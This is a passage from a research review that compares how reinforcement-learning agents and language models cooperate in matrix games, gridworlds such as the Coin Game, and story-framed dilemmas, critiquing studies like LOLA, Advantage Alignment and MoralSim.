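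|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to the larger network making the harder behaviour easier to learn, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

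The two gridworlds rank small-network and large-network agents in opposite orders, so two gridworld measures of cooperation can disagree about which agents cooperate more. A payoff table would not predict this, because both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment varied Wolfpack's group bonus, and at some settings Wolfpack is a Chicken or a Stag Hunt. The explanation for the opposite rankings also needs a direct test, such as rewarding small-network agents for hitting a rival to see whether they can learn to do it.

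Caring about future rewards helps sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defector has more to lose from retaliation. In Gathering, however, patient agents knocked out rivals more often, because doing so takes time now but brings extra apples later. Even patient agents stayed peaceful, though, on maps where apples regrew faster than one agent could collect them.

### Tit-for-tat with five numbers and with a neural network

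Two ordinary learners usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes the partner's learning into account, which is called opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the first player's expected return. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

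V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step, the small change to θ₂ that most improves the partner's own return. Since that step depends on θ₁, the agent can look for behaviour that teaches its partner to cooperate.

Each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and naive learners −1.98. Lee and colleagues reproduced these results closely, with averages of −1.04 and −1.98. The LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

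Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents also cooperated in the Coin Game, the gridworld where an agent loses points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. Later evidence is less favourable. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which introduced M-FOS, left a version of LOLA out of its Coin Game comparison because earlier work had found that this version achieved little even when the agents fully shared their rewards. No agent gains by defecting when rewards are shared, so the poor results came from a lack of skill.

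Part of LOLA's problem appears even without a gridworld. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy can be defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) kept the game the same but replaced the five numbers with neural networks. LOLA agents then often learned to defect unconditionally. Two networks that behaved identically but had different weights could behave very differently after a single LOLA update.

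Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, whereas LOLA limits the change in its weights. POLA produced reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA when the agents were neural networks. Agents that see images need a neural network, so a study that compares an agent defined by five numbers in a matrix game with a network agent in a gridworld changes both the game and the type of agent. Training the network agent on the matrix game as well would separate the two effects.

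### Shaping a partner in three environments

With newer methods, an agent observes its partner learning over many episodes and learns how to influence it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* tested three of these methods, Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, against naive learners. The table lists the agent's reward first and its partner's second. The last column shows results from a small version of Melting Pot's token-collecting Prisoner's Dilemma.

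| | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (per round) | Coin Game (per episode) | Token gridworld (per episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In every environment, all three methods raised the pair's total reward above that of two naive learners. But the highest total came from the Good Shepherd in the matrix game (−2.3), M-FOS in the Coin Game (5.40) and Shaper in the token gridworld (43.93). The benefit of shaping in the matrix game therefore carried over to the gridworlds, but the matrix game was a poor guide to which shaping method would help most.

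Shaper also seems to have exploited its partner in the matrix game but been close to an equal partner in the token gridworld. The usual payoffs in this research are −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting the other player and −3 for being exploited. If those apply here, Shaper's rewards imply that it cooperated in about 10% of matrix-game rounds while its partner nearly always cooperated. In the gridworld, about 40% of Shaper's coins were "cooperate" coins, compared with about 60% of its partner's. One likely reason for the difference is that Shaper could take most of the "defect" coins before its partner reached them, which a matrix game doesn't allow.

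Results also depend on how a method is trained. The M-FOS figures for the two gridworlds come from evolution strategies, which test many random variations of a policy and move it towards the better ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, M-FOS and its partner earned only 7.42 and 7.28 in the token gridworld.

### Why a good Coin Game score need not show reciprocity

The Good Shepherd earned more for itself in the Coin Game than any other method, although it has no memory of earlier steps. This puzzled Khan and colleagues, because an agent that can't remember a defection shouldn't be able to punish it. The same method scored zero in repeated matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice. Shaping a partner in that game requires memory.

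The explanation is the flaw mentioned earlier, that the players' positions often reveal a recent defection. For example, both players and a coin share a square in only 0.12% of starting positions. If it happens later in the game, both players must have gone for the same coin, and its replacement appeared underneath them, so one of them was going for a coin of the other's colour.

Zhao and colleagues define reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if others do. A Coin Game agent may do this only by using clues from the board, and it could stop reciprocating in a gridworld where defection leaves no such clues. A high score between two copies of an agent is even weaker evidence of reciprocity, because two agents that cooperate unconditionally earn as much as two that would retaliate against defection. Researchers need to pair the agent with a defector to tell the difference.

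Khan and colleagues also found that an experienced agent could collect the coins before a beginner reached them, so the beginner got too little reward to learn anything. The beginner's behaviour then provides little evidence about shaping. They recommend checking that new partners can still learn when they play against a competent agent.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different versions of the Coin Game. In Lee and colleagues' version, two coins are always on the board, and a player loses 2 points when the other steals their coin. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with one coin on the board at a time, where the loss is 3 points.

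### Five methods in matrix games and the Coin Game

Lee and colleagues provide the broadest comparison across the two levels. They developed DUOS, which learns its own rule for updating a policy, and tested it alongside established methods. The most useful scores for measuring cooperation come from self-play, in which an agent meets a copy of itself, because exploiting a copy doesn't raise the average. In each game, the best method in the tournament scores 1 and the worst 0. (The lowest scorer in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not play all the games and isn't shown.)

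| Self-play score | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Naive learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Shaper | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The five methods rank fairly similarly in the Coin Game and the matrix Prisoner's Dilemma, with a Kendall's tau of 0.6. The Prisoner's Dilemma ranking is less similar to those in the other matrix games, with a tau of 0.4 for Chicken and −0.2 for the Stag Hunt. In this small sample, the kind of dilemma seems to affect the ranking more than whether the game is a matrix game or a gridworld. But two random orders of five methods would reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Another limitation is that DUOS played Chicken and the Stag Hunt with a rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

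The rankings agree, but the agents cooperated much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. In the Coin Game, DUOS earned only 0.014 points per step in self-play. I calculate from the rules that two agents that always walked straight to their own coins would earn about 0.7 each. Agents that ignore the colours also score near zero, so the 1.00 in the table means only that no other method in the tournament did better.

 

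The agents had only 16 short episodes to learn, so they may have lacked the skill to do more. A version of DUOS trained only in self-play averaged about 0.07 points per step, and its reward was still rising late in the run.

DUOS also worked differently in matrix games and gridworlds. After 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. This is good evidence of shaping, because the naive learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time.

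The Coin Game has too many situations for the same kind of rule, so Lee and colleagues used a simpler one that could only shrink or reverse ordinary learning steps. DUOS learned to leave those steps almost unchanged, so it was in effect an ordinary learner. It still earned more per step than the naive learner (0.230 versus −0.216), so someone who looked only at the rewards could have concluded that shaping had carried over to the gridworld.

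*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also takes one method from matrix games to a gridworld. The method consistently reached the best joint outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a traveler's dilemma, even when the payoffs were unequal. The gridworld, CleanUp-Lite, lets agents punish each other with a beam. The matrix games have no such option, so agents could cooperate in the gridworld to avoid punishment but in the matrix games for another reason.

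### Turning a gridworld back into two choices

If an agent fails to cooperate in a gridworld, we need to know whether it learned to prefer defection or never learned how to cooperate. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a tool that could help. Their algorithm, GameDistill, reduces the Coin Game to a choice between two ready-made policies:

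1. Two untrained agents move around at random. Whenever one scores, GameDistill saves the last three states of the board.
2. A neural network learns to predict the players' rewards and the coin's colour from these states.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the network's internal representations into two groups, which turn out to correspond to taking one's own coins and taking the partner's.
4. GameDistill trains one policy on each group.

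The red agent took 8.4% of the blue coins when it followed the cooperative policy and 99.4% when it followed the defecting policy. With these policies, an agent only has to decide which one to follow at each step of the real game, much as in a repeated matrix game.

Badjatiya and colleagues combined this with a learning rule that makes an agent imagine the last round repeating itself. The imagined return is

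(1 + γ + … + γ^(κ−1)) × last reward + γ^κ × actual future return,

where κ is a random number of repetitions from 1 to 10. With γ = 0.96 and κ = 10, the sum in brackets is about 8.4. An agent that has just lost 3 points to a defector therefore imagines losing about 25, and quickly learns to defect in return. Exploitation stops paying, which leaves mutual cooperation as the better of the two stable outcomes.

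The methods ranked the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new rule averaged −1.0 per round, LOLA −1.2 and selfish learners −2.0. In the Coin Game, agents with the new rule collected almost only coins of their own colour, while half the coins selfish learners collected were their own colour and LOLA was in between. But the new rule was combined with GameDistill in the Coin Game. If the other learners had to choose single moves, part of the new rule's advantage there came from having an easier task.

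The cooperation also depended on the partner. When Badjatiya and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with a partner that always cooperated, it learned to defect every time. Its near-perfect score with a similar learner is therefore poor evidence of a general tendency to cooperate.

GameDistill would be more useful if every learning rule were run both with and without its two ready-made policies. A rule that cooperates only when given them probably lacks the skill to cooperate without them, while one that defects either way has learned to prefer defection. This test would be harder to run in a game like Gathering, where aggression is a matter of degree. Even in the Coin Game, the designers helped the method by training its network to predict the coin's colour.

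### Advantage Alignment, from payoff tables to bargaining

Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, has perhaps the widest range of tests. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner, so the training signal at step t becomes

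A₁(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂(t).

A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, and β sets the strength of the new term. Training favours actions that help the partner when the sum is positive, meaning recent play has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when the sum is negative. For example, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a partner's advantage of 1, a past sum of 2 adds 1.8 to the signal, and −2 subtracts 1.8.

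In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents played much like tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors couldn't exploit them. Testing agents against these other strategies as well gives better evidence of reciprocity than self-play alone.

Duque and colleagues also tested the method in Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's seven-player game about a shared stock of apples. Five copies of the agent played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0. The best of the other methods scored 0.94. The 1.63 may overstate how well the method usually does, because Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and picked the best agent from ten training runs.

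Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma result. They found no released code for that experiment, so they rebuilt it, and none of their six runs succeeded. Their version may have differed from the original in some important detail. LOQA, a related method, worked in one of three runs with its published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. If a method's result in a matrix game is hard to repeat, we learn little from comparing it with a gridworld result.

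*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models. The study used no gridworld, so it bears only indirectly on the comparison with matrix games, but it does extend the method to richer tasks. The models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with options called A and B, and two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, they divide items that each player may value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they exchange messages and then divide coins whose value depends on private information.

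Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each model learns only from its own reward. All of them learned greedy policies in all three games, so in this case behavior in the matrix game correctly predicted behavior in the bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, models told each other the truth about their private information but still claimed all the coins.

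Advantage Alignment usually kept a small Qwen model from ending up in greedy play, but it failed in two of eight runs. Piche and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows average rewards over three runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older versions of the agent as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
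| Without comparing games that share the same random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the term for the partner | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect of removing the partner term, but it barely distinguishes the other versions from the full method. In other games, those versions failed: without older partners, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, and without the comparison of similar games, they learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split. That comparison makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the game has no random events. A simple game can therefore test the central idea well but miss faults that matter in a more complicated game.

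The full method cooperated with an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma but took advantage of one in Split No-Comm, where it earned 134 to its partner's 102.7.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly shows that language models can learn to shape their partners in repeated matrix games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those partners earned less than they would have from mutual defection.

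Language models also allow a more direct test, because a model fine-tuned on the Prisoner's Dilemma can read the rules of Trust-and-Split, so researchers can give the same trained agent both games. If it cooperated in a game it had never trained on, that would be evidence of a disposition to cooperate. Training a separate agent on each game can't provide that evidence.

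## Do language models cooperate equally in a payoff table and in a story with the same payoffs?

Language models usually don't cooperate equally in the two formats. Changing the story while keeping the same payoffs has shifted some models' cooperation rates by tens of percentage points. The models' ranking stays the same as in the table if all their rates shift together, but it can reverse if some shift much more than others.

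### Three steps from table to story

Turning a payoff table into a story can change the names of the options, the social setting, and what is morally at stake. The table below shows these changes one step at a time for the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1.

| | What the model reads | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table | Choose J or F. If both choose J, each gets 3 points. If only one chooses F, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both choose F, each gets 1. | |
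| New labels | J becomes "cooperate fairly" and F becomes "exploit the other player". | Words that praise or condemn a choice |
| Social setting | Two managers share a well. Each keeps to a quota or pumps freely, and the points become millions. | A relationship, and expectations about how the other will behave |
| Moral content | The managers have also signed a contract to keep to the quota, or a village depends on the same well. | A promise to break, or an outsider to harm |

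The moral step can change the game. Suppose a model counts harm to the village as a loss of 2 points. Pumping is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 if the neighbour keeps to the quota and 1 − 2 = −1 if the neighbour pumps. Keeping to the quota is still worth 3 and 0, so it is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. The model no longer faces a dilemma, although the payoffs in the prompt are the same. If it cooperates more in this version, it may be giving weight to the harm to the village and none to the neighbour's payoff.

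Most studies take two or three of these steps at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the models' choices.

### Business partners and friends

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) was an early test of whether the social setting affects cooperation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Each game had five settings, including a business meeting, a conversation between friends and an international summit. Each model faced every combination 300 times, for a total of 18,000 decisions. The relationship between the players strongly affected how often the models cooperated.

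In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reexamined two of the five settings. They read cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts and recalculated from those, without running a new experiment. The table shows the rates in the business setting first and among friends second.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
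| Chicken | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the setting from business to friends reversed the order of the three models, and GPT-3.5 went from most cooperative to least. In Chicken, GPT-4 moved from last place to first. The order hardly changed in the other two games, apart from near ties at 100%. So the order changed substantially only in the two games where a player gains by exploiting a cooperator.

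Three models are too few to show how often this happens. The business rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma are also so close to zero that they barely differ between models. But GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% is far too large to be noise. These models are several generations old, so their exact rates now matter less than the fact that such a reversal can happen.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues sum up the effect in two numbers. Cooperation is 0.307 higher among friends than in business, and "strategic robustness" is 0.783. Robustness is 1 if a model chooses each option equally often in both settings, and 0 if it always picks one option in the first setting and the other option in the second. The formula is

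robustness = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates in the table give a robustness of about 0.94 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4.

Both summary numbers understate the effect in the charts, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every difference by 30% to be cautious. Without the shrinkage, cooperation rises by 0.438 and robustness is about 0.69. Their narrow 95% interval for robustness, 0.774 to 0.790, reflects only the number of trials. It doesn't account for errors in reading the charts or for how results might differ with other models or stories.

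Robustness also differs from rank agreement. If every model's cooperation rate rose from about 5% to about 95%, robustness would be only about 0.29, but the models could still rank in the same order. GPT-3.5 has the highest robustness here because it cooperates fairly rarely in both settings. Its rate changed little while the other two models' rates rose above it, which reversed the ranking.

Both settings are stories, so this comparison bears only indirectly on whether a story agrees with a bare table.

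### New labels for the same options

Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that researchers should test how much small changes in a prompt alter their results. They reported the experiments in more detail in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). The October paper describes the May results as a selection from the same simulation settings, and the main figures nearly match (76 and 75.2 percentage points for the largest effect in GPT-5.2), so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

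Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and each version of the prompt had 30 runs. Ye and colleagues described the game in three ways:

- **Canonical.** The prompt named the game and called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect".
- **Moralized.** The options were to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. The name of the game was gone.
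- **Risk.** The prompt called cooperating safer but vulnerable, and defecting riskier but potentially more rewarding.

All three stated the same payoffs and told the model to maximize its points. The table shows how the cooperation rate changed, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
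| Canonical to moralized | +19.3* | +0.8 | −9.0 | +2.2* |
| Canonical to risk | +4.7 | +3.3* | −7.5 | −6.7* |

GPT-5.2 rose 19 points under the moralized prompt and Gemini fell about 9, so GPT-5.2 gained about 28 points on Gemini. We can't infer the models' ranking from these changes, but if GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini by less than 28 points under the canonical prompt, it would lead with the new labels. Gemini's fall could be chance, however, and without it the relative gain would be 19 points.

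Part of GPT-5.2's change came from playing against itself. The moral labels changed its cooperation by 19.3 points in self-play, compared with an average of 11.7 against four scripted partners. In self-play, when both copies become a little more willing to cooperate, each also meets a more cooperative partner. Claude Haiku's cooperation changed more against scripted partners (5.8 points) than against itself (0.8 points). A study that uses self-play for the table and scripted partners for the story could mistake the effect of changing partners for an effect of the story.

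The risk version is a poor test of framing because its description is misleading. A cooperator can end a round with 0 points, while a defector always gets at least 1, so defecting is safer in any single round. A model that changes its behaviour may simply be acting on that description.

The largest effect came from the formatting of the prompt rather than from labels or stories. Ye and colleagues also gave each model a short persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was a paragraph and in 23.0% when nearly the same content was a bulleted list. The list lowered cooperation by 77.7 percentage points in Claude Haiku, 35.7 in Gemini and 1.3 in DeepSeek.

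Turning a payoff table into a story usually changes the format too. If GPT-5.2 gets the payoffs as a list in one test and in paragraphs in the other, the format alone might explain any difference in cooperation. Researchers should therefore also describe the payoffs in paragraphs without a story, or list them within the story.

The rates may also depend on details that nobody meant to test. The experiment with the three descriptions also used the paragraph version of the persona. In that experiment, the moral labels raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so its rate under the canonical prompt was at most 80.7%. With the same persona in the other experiment, it cooperated 98.2% of the time, which is at least 17 points higher. Either some other part of the prompt differed, or the rate varies a lot from one experiment to the next.

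### Stories in which defecting is wrong

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of repeated games with a neutral version and three moral stories. In the privacy story, two AI companies decide whether to train on users' private data. In the green story, two makers of household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper, harmful one. In the contract story, two business partners have promised to report their earnings truthfully, but each can report zero instead.

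The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs in all three stories. In a month with 88 customers, two cooperators get 44 each, and two defectors get 30 each. If only one defects, it gets 66 and the cooperator gets 22. Since 66 + 22 equals 2 × 44, two players who took turns defecting would get as much as two who always cooperated. The game therefore narrowly misses one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions, but this makes little difference because the partners were scripts that always cooperated or always defected. Half of the runs included a rule that a company goes bankrupt if it earns less than 20 in a month. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

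Backmann and colleagues also ran a public goods game, but its moral versions are a weaker test of cooperation. The players got back only what they had paid in, split equally, so contributing moved money from one to the other and never increased the total. Moral reasons aside, the players gained nothing from mutual cooperation. The comparison below therefore uses only the Prisoner's Dilemma, with cooperation rates averaged over both kinds of partner, with and without the bankruptcy rule.

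| Cooperation rate | Neutral version | Average of the moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 33% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 1% |

The moral stories raised the average cooperation rate from 14% to 23%, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o gained 42 points and o3-mini lost 17, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still defected almost every time. Much of the ranking stayed the same, with 29 of the 36 pairs of models keeping their order (Kendall's tau of 0.61). Six of the seven reversals involve GPT-4o or o3-mini, and the seventh is between two models nearly tied at the bottom.

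The result for GPT-4o is the more trustworthy of the two exceptions, because its cooperation rate was at least 44% in each of the three stories. The result for o3-mini depends on a few runs. With a cooperative partner in the neutral version, o3-mini cooperated in every round of six runs and in no round of the other four. If two or three of those runs had gone differently, its neutral rate would have been much closer to its rate in the stories.

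The models' rankings are more similar between any two of the three stories than between a story and the neutral version. Tau is 0.78 for each pair of stories. Between the neutral version and the stories, it is 0.50 for privacy, 0.50 for green production and 0.72 for the contract. All four versions had the same number of runs, so a smaller neutral sample doesn't explain the difference. The moral stories may also measure something else, such as reluctance to break rules or harm outsiders, and GPT-4o may have more of it than its neutral score would suggest. With only nine models, though, one or two could account for most of the difference.

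Rewording a story seems to affect cooperation much less than replacing it with a different story. Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of two prompts and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The cooperation scores changed by 1.8 points on average. However, in three of the four combinations of model and prompt, the original score was already within 2 points of 0% or 100%, where a paraphrase has little room to change it. Only GPT-4o's score of 75% in the privacy story could have moved far in either direction.

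### When the models are far apart

A story is less likely to change which of two models cooperates more if their levels of cooperation are very different to begin with. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number to a pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Before contributing, players also chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

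Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Other reasoning models also tended to contribute less than ordinary ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a narrative version of the prompt on Llama and o1-mini to check whether these results depended on the dry wording of the rules. The patterns stayed largely the same, with Llama cooperating steadily and o1-mini defecting.

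This is direct evidence that a large difference between models can persist when a story replaces the plain rules. But the check compared only one pair of models, and their contributions under the plain rules were 13 tokens apart on a scale of 20. It doesn't show whether the story would preserve the order of models with closer contributions, such as GPT-4o (13.7 tokens) and DeepSeek-V3 (14.3).

*GT-HarmBench*, which showed 15 models the payoffs and the story both separately and together, remains a better design for that purpose.

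### Is a framing effect a mistake?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should choose the same way in both versions. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat framing effects as a reliability problem. They think an agent should respond mainly to a game's incentives and information, whether the prompt describes a business meeting or a friendly compromise. For example, a purchasing agent might bargain hard when a company tests it on payoff tables, but later give in to any supplier who sounds like a friend.

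However, a story contains information that a payoff table leaves out, including who the other player is, what that player probably expects, and who else could get hurt. People use such information too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. It would be odd to require a language model to ignore information that most people would consider relevant.

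A framing effect can be rational if the story changes what a model expects its partner to do. In the Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, let q be the probability the model assigns to its partner cooperating. Cooperating earns 4q on average, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.5. A friendly story that raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes the model's best choice from defecting to cooperating.

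This defence fails for Lorè and Heydari's results in Chicken. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, if the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 1 + 2q on average and defecting earns 4q, so a higher q makes defecting more attractive. A points-maximizing model that predicted its friend would cooperate should have defected, but GPT-4 went from never cooperating to cooperating 99% of the time. Expectations about the partner also can't explain GPT-4's increased cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

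A better defence is that the story makes the model give more weight to the other player's payoff. The self-interest level of the T = 4 Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.75, so a model that weights its own payoff at 0.8 and the other player's at 0.2 in a business story would always defect. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in a story about friends, it would always cooperate. A small change in the weights can therefore raise cooperation by nearly 100 points if the model is close to the threshold. GPT-4's choices fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that cooperates whenever the word "friend" appears, regardless of the payoffs.

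The MoralSim results are harder to explain by models misunderstanding the situation. The table shows the nine models' average cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for each kind of partner.

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 15% | 12% |
| Privacy | 17% | 21% |
| Green production | 25% | 24% |
| Contract | 40% | 11% |

The models cooperated much more with a cooperator than with a defector only in the contract story. This makes sense, because breaking the contract in return hurts only the partner who first broke it by hiding earnings. But a rival's pollution doesn't justify polluting, because customers and the environment suffer either way. The contrast was clearest in GPT-4o, which cooperated with a defector in about 9% of rounds in the contract story and about 61% in each of the other two. The payoffs were the same in all three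 stories, so the models must have been responding to something else, and they seem to have been right to do so.

Other framing effects are much harder to defend. A bulleted list gives GPT-5.2 no information about its partner or about anybody who might get hurt, so a drop of 75 points is a fault on either view. Ye and colleagues similarly separate changes that correspond to something meaningful in the situation being modelled from changes that only affect how a researcher implemented it. Dependence on the first kind limits where a conclusion holds, while a result that depends on the second kind may be an accident of the prompt.

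Moral labels fall somewhere in between. Ye and colleagues classify them as a change of wording, but GPT-5.2 earned 0.42 points more per round with them because both copies of the model cooperated more often. The prompts instructed the models to maximize points, which seems to leave no room for fairness, but GPT-5.2 played better even by that standard. It would therefore be strange to call the effect a mistake just because the payoffs stayed the same.

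The goal given in the prompt also matters. If the prompt tells a model to consider only its own points, the model has little reason to treat a friend differently in a one-shot game. If the prompt states no goal, as in MoralSim, the model has to work out its goal from the story, and different stories can reasonably lead to different goals.

Qwen's odd response to being called selfish or cooperative in the payoff-scaling study suggests that some changes in cooperation may come from comprehension errors. Researchers can catch such errors with comprehension questions, and can separately ask the model to predict what its partner will do.

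Researchers can also change the payoffs inside the story. Suppose a model cooperates with a friend 95% of the time when the temptation payoff is 4. If the rate stays the same when that payoff is 40, the model may be reacting to the word "friend" or giving a friend's payoff a lot of weight. If it also cooperates in a version where cooperating hurts both players, it has probably misinterpreted the game.

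## Do language models cooperate the same way when they must act in a gridworld?

The same language model can play both matrix games and gridworlds without retraining, but researchers have rarely compared its cooperation in the two. The closest study gave one model the same three goals in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, and different goals succeeded in each. Most other gridworld studies didn't also test their models in matrix games or natural-language scenarios, so they can't show whether the measures agree. They do show how much a model's apparent cooperation depends on the software that connects it to the gridworld.

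### From map to text, and from words to moves

A language model in a gridworld needs one program to describe the map and another to turn its answers into moves. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the map as a grid of symbols, but the models struggled to locate objects. The researchers then switched to sentences that gave each apple's coordinates and the tree it belonged to. The model replied with a high-level action, such as going to a position or immobilizing another player, and a program computed the individual steps.

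Each of these design choices moves the test closer to a matrix game or further away.

| | Closer to a matrix game | Further from a matrix game |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Sentences that explain the rules and list what is nearby | An image, or a small part of the map |
| What it chooses | Named options such as "clean dirt" | Single moves such as "turn left" |
| Who finds the way | A pathfinding program | The model |
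| How often it decides | Once per encounter | At every step |

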